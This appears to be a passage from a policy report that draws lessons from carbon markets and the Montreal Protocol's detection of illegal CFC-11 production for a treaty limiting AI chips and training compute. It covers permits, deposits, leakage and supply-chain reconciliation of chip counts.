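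A power company can measure how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it pumps into the ground, but it is harder to prove that a chip has been used safely. Certified destruction is the best proof, but it makes the chip useless. For chips that stay in service, slow connections to outside networks and verified logs offer partial proof. A safety test of the finished model is weaker evidence because it covers only the dangers the testers thought to look for.

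A credit for safe use should also expire. Carbon stored in sound rock stays there, but a chip that a hospital uses this year can be used to train a weapon-design model next year. A government could hold a deposit of $10,000 and return $2,000 after each year of verified safe use. The owner would have money at stake until the end of the fifth year, when most chips are near the end of their working lives.

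The larger risk is giving firms credits for cuts they didn't make. Suppose a factory would have emitted 100 tonnes, but officials believe it would have emitted 120. If it emits 99, it earns 21 credits for a real reduction of one tonne. Other companies can use those credits to emit 21 tonnes, so total emissions rise by 20. Mansur adds that the firms with the most overstated baselines are the most likely to join such a scheme.

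The same thing would happen with chips. An online shop that uses its chips to recommend products was never going to train a frontier model, but it would be among the first to claim a safe-use credit. If chipmakers could buy that credit and produce more chips, the treaty would expand the world's supply without preventing any frontier training. Safe-use credits are therefore much less risky as cash refunds than as additions to a quota.

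### Chips and computation at the border

A government that charges its own producers for carbon has to charge imports too, or production will move abroad. This is easy for coal and oil, because customs officers can weigh the fuel. It is much harder for steel, because identical beams can come from clean or dirty furnaces. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest charging a rate based on average emissions and letting a foreign company prove that its own are lower.

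The EU has done something similar since January 2026. Importers of iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen must account for the emissions from producing them, at the EU's carbon price. Those importing less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, according to the Irish Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2025, updated October 2026). The first payments are due by 30 September 2027, according to the World Bank's *ETS EU*.

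Customs officers can look up an imported chip's speed from its model number, just as they can test imported coal for its carbon content. Imported computation is harder to measure, like the emissions from making imported steel. A company can train a model in another country and bring home only the weights, and officials can't tell from the weights how much computation went into them. They could assume a standard figure and let the developer provide evidence for a lower one, but outside estimates of training compute are rough, and a developer could supply false logs.

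Companies can also comply by rearranging who buys what, which Mansur calls reshuffling. If a regulated region counts the emissions from imported electricity, generators can sell it their cleanest power and send their coal power elsewhere, with no change in total emissions. A cloud company could likewise serve customers in treaty countries from its inspected data centres and everyone else from its other data centres.

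Mansur's analysis of leakage supports requiring chip factories to hold the permits. Other things being equal, he would regulate the stage where unregulated foreign suppliers are least able to expand. A country outside the treaty could build a data centre in a year or two if it could get the chips, but it would need far longer to build an advanced chip industry, unless, like China, it already had one.

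### Few permit holders or better targeting

Mansur combines these considerations into a single cost for each stage at which a government might regulate:

cost = cheap reductions missed + (number of firms × cost of checking each) + harm from leakage + net loss from flawed credits

The best stage is the one with the lowest total. For chips, the main candidates compare as follows.

| Permit holder | Number | What the permit can depend on | What it misses |
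|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Fewer than 20 plants | Number and speed of new chips | How anyone uses them, and all older chips |
| Data-centre operators | Perhaps 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts, most with few AI chips | Chips installed, total computation, declared work | Small sites and false declarations |
| AI developers | Few with a high threshold, many with a low one | Size, purpose and safeguards of each training run | Runs that nobody reports |

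The cost of checking matters less for chips than for cars. If permanent inspectors cost $5 million a year per site, inspecting 1,000 data centres would cost $5 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic probably spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The EU already supervises some 12,400 permit holders, and those responsible for more than 99 percent of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in 2024. The main drawback of a downstream permit for AI is that inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets.

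A downstream carbon system can also tolerate gaps that a chip treaty can't. In 2024, 15 countries left 621 small installations out of the EU system and covered them with other measures. These installations emitted only 0.3 percent as much as those inside the system. Each tonne does the same harm, so a gap of that size hardly matters. But 0.3 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 is about 60,000, and an owner who had them all could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 16 months.

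The best point of obligation may change. Mansur expects better technology to make it cheaper to monitor large numbers of polluters, which would favour moving the obligation downstream. Meters inside chips could likewise make it cheaper to monitor compute users, so a treaty could begin with permits for chip factories and add permits for users as the meters are shown to be reliable.

### How to avoid charging twice

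Systems that regulate at two points can charge for the same carbon twice. In Mansur's example, a refinery pays for the carbon in its fuel oil, then sells the oil to a power plant that also pays for its emissions. The plant then has too strong an incentive to cut emissions relative to other emitters, so the country pays more than it needs to for the total reduction. Metcalf and Weisbach would not tax swaps of stocks between refineries, which are common, because this could also charge for the same carbon twice.

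Under ETS2, suppliers account only for fuel that goes to the sectors the scheme covers, so they have to know who their customers are. California subtracts from a natural gas supplier's obligation the gas it delivers to plants that have their own obligations. A chip treaty could similarly exempt chips sold to licensed data centres that buy permits for their computation. However, the exemption would help smugglers if licensed buyers could resell the chips undetected.

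A deposit avoids the problem better. Suppose the manufacturer pays $10,000 per H100, and the treaty later charges $200 for every 10^21 FLOP. The owner of a chip running at 40 percent of capacity would owe about $2,500 a year, which the authorities would take out of the deposit. After four years the deposit would be gone and the owner would pay directly. An owner who destroyed the chip after two years would get about $5,000 back.

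Each computation is then charged once, and owners have a reason to economise from the first day because they can recover whatever they don't use. If a chip vanishes, the treaty body keeps the balance. The scheme still needs a trustworthy meter. Without one, the authorities could charge for each chip by the month, which would at least give owners a reason to retire chips they hardly use.

Two caps work differently from two charges. If a treaty limits both chips and total computation, the tighter limit determines how much computing people can do, and permits for the looser one become nearly worthless. Governments might still want the looser cap as a safeguard in case enforcement of the tighter one fails.

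### Tradable permits for training runs

In February 2026, the World Economic Forum published Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which proposes applying the carbon-trading model to AI. The views are Christoph's, not the Forum's. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, based on their computation and signs of capability, and cap the total computation for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits measured in units of compute, and could trade them.

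Independent evaluators would examine each developer, and permits would be weighted by risk, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would make it cheaper to comply than to cheat. Governments would auction the permits and could spend the money on auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them.

Christoph argues that carbon markets succeeded because they regulated something measurable, and that compute is even easier to measure, since cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour. He concedes that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split their work to stay below a threshold, and that monitoring could turn into surveillance. But he thinks imperfect pricing is better than none. The EU system issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, yet by his figure emissions under it have since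 fallen by about 47 percent. Subsidies for renewable power also contributed to that fall.

Putting the obligation on developers suits a product whose harm depends on how it is used, and the risk weighting gives them a reason to add safeguards, which a factory quota would not. The metering is less complete than Christoph suggests. A cloud bill records chip-hours but not what the chips computed, and a company that uses its own chips may have no bill. Carbon accounts are often indirect too. Every shipping company that reported to the EU for 2024 calculated its emissions instead of measuring them at the funnel, which works because fuel has a fixed carbon content.

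Risk weighting also loosens the cap. Suppose the regulator issues permits for 10^27 FLOP, and developers with good evaluations need only half as many permits for the same compute. If every developer earns a good evaluation, together they can use 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That may be acceptable if the safeguards halve the danger. But if the evaluators are too generous, the treaty will allow more risk than intended, just as inflated carbon credits allow more emissions. Christoph would let countries recognise each other's audits, which would give developers a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

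Trading permits is harder to defend. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so carbon permits can go to anyone. It matters a great deal who holds AI permits, because permits for 10^27 FLOP could cover ten runs of 10^26 FLOP or a single run ten times as large, and the single run may well produce the most dangerous model. A market would let the richest developer buy all the permits and use them for one run, so the regulator would need a separate ceiling on each run.

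The cap would also have to fall much faster than Europe's carbon cap, which shrinks each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed reference amount. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a compute cap has to fall by two-thirds a year just to hold capabilities level.

Penalties would also work less well for AI training than for carbon. A European company that fails to surrender an allowance pays €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowance. This works because an allowance surrendered late can still offset the extra tonne. If a developer saves $50 million by training without permits and auditors would catch it one time in ten, a fine has to exceed $500 million to deter it. Even then, the fine doesn't remove the model, and no regulator can fine a government that trains in secret. Permits of this kind could ration the training that a treaty allows, but governments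 would still need inspectors to stop illegal training.

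## Checking reported figures against the world: the CFC-11 case

In most checks proposed for a chip treaty, inspectors compare figures reported by governments or companies with what they find in factories, data centres or computer logs. Under the Montreal Protocol, each party also reports its own production and trade, but scientists can test whether those reports are plausible by measuring the banned gases in the air, without any party's permission. In 2018 they found strong signs that somebody was still making CFC-11, years after countries had reported stopping.

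### A gas that declined too slowly

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the treaty's worldwide phase-out took full effect in 2010. After that, emissions should have come only from the CFC-11 left in old foam and cooling equipment, and should have fallen each year.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air in flasks about once a week at 12 sites far from any factory. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used these samples and automatic instruments to track CFC-11. Its concentration fell by about 0.85 percent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4 percent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from 54,000 to 67,000. The margin is one standard deviation, as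 it is for the other emission figures below.

Other measurements supported this. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half. Most emissions come from the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a growing difference suggests a new northern source. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was high in industrial pollutants from East Asia was also high in CFC-11, but only after 2012.

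### From concentration to emissions

Sunlight slowly destroys CFC-11 in the upper atmosphere, and a molecule's average time in the air is called its lifetime. If scientists know the lifetime, they can calculate emissions from the amount of gas in the air:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount in the air ÷ lifetime

The table applies this to the two periods, using a lifetime of 57.5 years, one of the values Montzka and colleagues used. The amounts in the air are rough conversions from measured concentrations. The yearly fall is 0.85 percent in the first period and 0.5 percent, the average for 2014 to 2018, in the second.

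| Thousand tonnes | 2002–2012 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | 5,800 | 5,400 |
| Destroyed each year | 101 | 94 |
| Yearly fall in the amount | 49 | 27 |
| Emissions | 52 | 67 |

The results are close to the published 54,000 and 67,000 tonnes, even though the published model is more detailed and treats the two hemispheres and the upper atmosphere separately.

When Montzka and colleagues wrote, the best estimate of CFC-11's lifetime was 52 years, within a range of 43 to 67. Across that range, the table's method gives emissions for 2002–2012 of 37,000 to 86,000 tonnes a year. But the rise between the two periods stays between 13,000 and 16,000 tonnes, because a wrong lifetime shifts both results by nearly the same amount. Scientists could therefore be fairly sure that emissions had risen without knowing exactly how high they were.

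Changing winds were a more serious problem. If less air depleted of CFC-11 comes down from the upper atmosphere, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even when emissions stay the same. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models driven by weather records. They found that changing winds might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions, but the models could not reproduce the measurements with constant emissions.

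### Subtracting the leak from old foam

A rise in emissions doesn't prove new production, because the gas could come from the bank. Investigators have to subtract the expected leak:

unexplained emissions = total emissions − bank × share that leaks each year

Montzka and colleagues started from an estimated bank of 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, mostly in foam. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes that year would be 3.8 percent of the bank. If nobody was making CFC-11, the bank would have shrunk to about 960,000 tonnes by the start of 2016, and emissions of 67,000 tonnes would be 7 percent of it. The share leaking each year would have had to almost double in eight years.

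They could find no good reason for such a change. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but that should have raised emissions first in the developed countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Factories can also make some CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but they should make little and capture most of it. Unreported new production was the most likely explanation left.

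Uncertainty about the bank had delayed this conclusion. Even around 2020, estimates of its size ranged from 1 million to 2 million tonnes. If 3 to 4 percent leaks each year, expected emissions would be between 30,000 and 80,000 tonnes, so all 67,000 tonnes could have been lawful leakage from old products. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* likewise describes how uncertain leak rates and lifetimes limit any estimate of illicit emissions.

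An earlier warning came after 2002, when the decline in concentration did not speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 as forecasters had expected. For a decade, faster leaks, a longer atmospheric lifetime or secret production could each have explained the difference. The abrupt change after 2012 made the bank of CFC-11 in old refrigerators and walls an unlikely cause, because millions of them would not all start leaking faster at once.

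### Where the gas came from

Remote stations can show that the world's emissions have risen, but they are poor at locating the source. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2019) used stations much closer to the suspected region, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When wind carries polluted air from a source to a station, the CFC-11 reading jumps above its background level. The researchers used weather data to model how the plumes travelled (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). They then worked out which pattern of emissions would produce the readings.

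Researchers found that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, emissions of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11 were also higher than expected in the region, which suggests that factories there were making the gas as well as using it.

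Subtracting the 7,000 tonnes that were located from the global rise of 13,000 leaves 6,000 tonnes that nobody located. The combined error is also about 6,000 tonnes, so there could have been a second large source elsewhere, or the remainder could have been close to zero. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma receive little air from western China or most other industrial regions, and too few stations elsewhere could trace emissions from those regions.

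The measurements also could not show which industry was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already carried out investigations on the ground, which it says exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 in China's polyurethane foam industry (EIA, 2021). The New York Times also reported on foam makers, and Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings in 2019 but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties.

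### The fall after 2018

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in 2019. Two independent measurement networks showed the decline. At Mauna Loa, the link between CFC-11 and East Asian pollution disappeared. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the global decline since 2014–2017, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too.

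The decline came before the Covid-19 pandemic slowed factories, and Montzka and colleagues think increased enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it. The timing fits that explanation, but Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied. Some producers may have stopped before inspectors reached them. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado that took part in the work, called the case the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

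The amount of CFC-11 made by the illegal factories is still very uncertain. Without new production, emissions should have kept falling after 2010, so emissions from illegal production were larger than the 13,000-tonne rise. The 2021 paper estimates the excess at 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018. Foam also traps much of the gas. If 40 percent escapes during manufacture, 20,000 tonnes of excess emissions imply 50,000 tonnes of production, with 30,000 tonnes left in new foam.

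Montzka and colleagues estimate average production of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, a range that allows for different kinds of foam. By the start of 2020, this had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the bank. Developing countries' reported production peaked below 50,000 tonnes in the late 1990s, which is some reason to doubt the higher figures. The air measurements showed that illegal production existed and then mostly stopped, but they would have been a poor basis for calculating a fine.

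### Other gases since then

Emission trends for other banned gases are mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the decline as evidence that the phase-out succeeded. But global emissions of HCFC-141b, a common replacement for CFC-11 in foam, rose again between 2017 and 2021. This rise doesn't prove a violation, because developing countries have until 2030 to complete their phase-out and old foam also leaks the gas.

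The largest discrepancy is in HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and the by-product whose emissions are counted plant by plant under the treaty. Since 2020 the treaty has required parties to destroy it as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* estimates global emissions of 14,000 ± 900 tonnes in 2023, about five times what countries had reported for 2021. Reports can therefore be inaccurate even when only a few sites have to be counted.

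EIA says nobody can identify the sources of about 75 percent of HFC-23 emissions, according to Cooling Post. In November 2026 the treaty's parties again discussed the gap between measured and reported emissions. They encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reports. With CFC-11, investigators could connect the gas to particular provinces and an industry, which gave a government something to act on. Showing only that global emissions exceed the reported total puts much less pressure on any one country.

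Air measurements also include gases that the treaty's definitions leave out, such as leaked feedstock chemicals. According to research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Researchers have built some new stations, and *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* describes two in Zhejiang province that detect emissions from the region better than Gosan does. But at the November meeting the parties could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host more stations, so they made no decision.

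### AI has no shared atmosphere

An inspector can check a report at the stage the treaty controls by visiting a CFC factory, but the owner can prepare for the visit and the government can refuse it. A scientist in Hawaii measures the amount of CFC-11 in the air, which no party controls. Even if a government shut out every inspector, the gas would still escape, spread around the world and stay in the air for about 50 years. CFC-11 has no natural source, so all of it comes from human activity.

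Unlike CFC-11, a chip leaves no lasting, identifiable trace in other countries, and its owner can keep both the chip and its results in one building. Chip inspectors would therefore need to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

Electricity use and heat are the closest equivalents to atmospheric measurements of CFC-11, because every working chip uses power and turns nearly all of it into heat. But national electricity statistics are far too coarse to reveal undeclared chips. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts, less than 0.01 percent of China's average demand of roughly 1,100 gigawatts. An error of 0.1 percent in the national figure could hide more than a million H100s.

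Measurements of individual sites are more useful. A declared site with 20,000 H100s should draw about 20 megawatts. If thermal images and the size of its power lines suggest 35 megawatts, inspectors could reasonably ask for an explanation. But if such estimates can be off by 20 percent, the site could hold 4,000 extra chips without looking unusual. Running at 40 percent of capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the Scher draft's upper limit, in about a week. A secret site could also be harder to detect if it sat beside a steelworks or discharged its heat into a river.

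### Chips and models that turn up unexpectedly

A chip found where none should exist is strong evidence. For example, the teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC without relying on anyone's sales reports. Inspectors could look for such chips by buying second-hand ones and checking their serial numbers against the treaty's register. If 2 percent of the chips on the market were unregistered, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

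This works only for chips that someone sells. Smugglers have to sell their chips, but a government that has diverted chips for a secret project has good reason to keep them off the market. CFC-11, by contrast, escapes into the air whether or not its owner wants it to. For a state project, the nearest equivalent to a leak is probably an employee disclosing the project.

A released model can also be evidence. Suppose a country declares no training run above 10^24 FLOP, but one of its companies releases a model that seems to have needed a hundred times as much compute. Either somebody broke the limit, or the company has much better algorithms, or it trained the model on a larger model's answers. Vladimir Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models fell by a factor of four after the company's December disclosure. If errors of that size are normal, an estimate would have to exceed 4 × 10^24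 FLOP before it was good evidence of a breach. Old comparisons would also become less reliable every year as algorithms improved. And a government can keep its most dangerous model secret, so that nobody outside can test it.

### Reconciling the supply chain

A more systematic check would compare the number of chips at each step, from memory production to the register of installed chips. Memory makers, packaging firms, chip sellers and data-centre owners often work in different countries and have different interests. To hide a diversion, a cheat would have to make all their figures agree.

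In a hypothetical year, memory makers deliver 8.8 million stacks. Packaging firms add 400,000 to their stocks and use the other 8.4 million, enough to start 1,050,000 packages at eight stacks per chip. If 95 percent of them work, the firms should finish 997,500 chips. They report 990,000, so 7,500 are missing.

Sellers add 40,000 finished chips to their warehouses, which should leave 950,000 sold, but they report 948,000. Of those, 30,000 are still on their way to customers at the end of the year, so 918,000 should appear in the register, but owners have registered 890,000.

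| Step | Expected | Reported | Missing | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to packages | 997,500 | 990,000 | 7,500 | 14,000 |
| Packages to sales | 950,000 | 948,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Sales to register | 918,000 | 890,000 | 28,000 | 10,000 |
| Whole chain | 927,500 | 890,000 | 37,500 | 18,000 |

The typical error is one standard deviation. The error at the memory step is based on the assumption that inspectors know the packaging yield to within one percentage point and the change in memory stocks to within 80,000 stacks. At the other steps, the error comes from chips in warehouses or in transit. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the error for the whole chain is 18,000 rather than 29,000.

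If inspectors investigated any discrepancy larger than twice the typical error, honest reports would trigger an investigation only about 2 percent of the time. The 37,500 chips missing from the whole chain barely exceed this threshold, but the 28,000 missing between sale and registration exceed it easily. Comparing neighbouring steps is therefore more sensitive than comparing only memory with the register, and it shows inspectors where to look.

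The same error determines how much a cheat could take undetected. A diversion of exactly twice the typical error has only an even chance of triggering an investigation, because other errors may hide part of it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the diversion must be about 3.65 times the typical error:

| Where chips go missing | Diversion with an even chance of detection | Diversion with a 95 percent chance |
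|---|---|---|
| Between memory and packages | 28,000 | 51,000 |
| Between packages and sales | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Between sales and register | 20,000 | 36,500 |

At 40 percent of capacity, 51,000 chips equivalent to the H100 would take about 19 months to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but only 14 hours for one of 10^24 FLOP. This reconciliation could therefore help enforce a high ceiling on training, but not one as low as the Scher draft's.

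If errors vary randomly from year to year, three years of records make a steady diversion easier to find, because the missing chips add up faster than the errors do. But if a packaging firm understated its yield by one point every year, the error would be about 10,000 chips each year, and inspectors might come to accept it as normal. Errors also grow with production. At ten million chips a year, one point of packaging yield is about 100,000 chips.

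Reconciling figures still depends on reports, unlike measuring CFC-11 in the air. It works best while a few firms in different countries supply the memory and do the packaging. If one country made its own memory, dies and packages, its government could report false figures that agreed with each other. Inspectors would also have to reconcile figures for logic dies, to cover chips without high-bandwidth memory.

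### How fast the check has to be

The CFC-11 rise began around 2013, scientists announced it in 2018, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls the quick detection an important scientific success. Five years was quick enough because CFC-11 accumulates over decades. The 2021 paper estimates that the illegal CFC-11 will add less than 2.5 percent to the chlorine from other gases if the reductions last.

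A five-year delay would make the same kind of check nearly useless against AI breakout. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in under ten months, possibly before inspectors had completed one annual reconciliation. Inspectors could compare the figures every month, but the uncertainty about chips in transit would be about as large for a month as for a year. In the invented example, a monthly check would still reliably detect a diversion between sale and registration only if about 36,500 chips were missing, nearly half of a month's sales. Inspectors should therefore update a running total each month instead of judging each month separately.

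They would also need records from before the cap. Regular measurements of CFC-11 began in the 1970s, so scientists had decades of data to help them recognise an unusual change. In the invented reconciliation, 28,000 missing chips are suspicious only because inspectors know the typical error at that step is 10,000. Governments could measure the typical error by collecting production, stock and shipping figures for a few years before any limit takes effect, when companies have less reason to falsify them.
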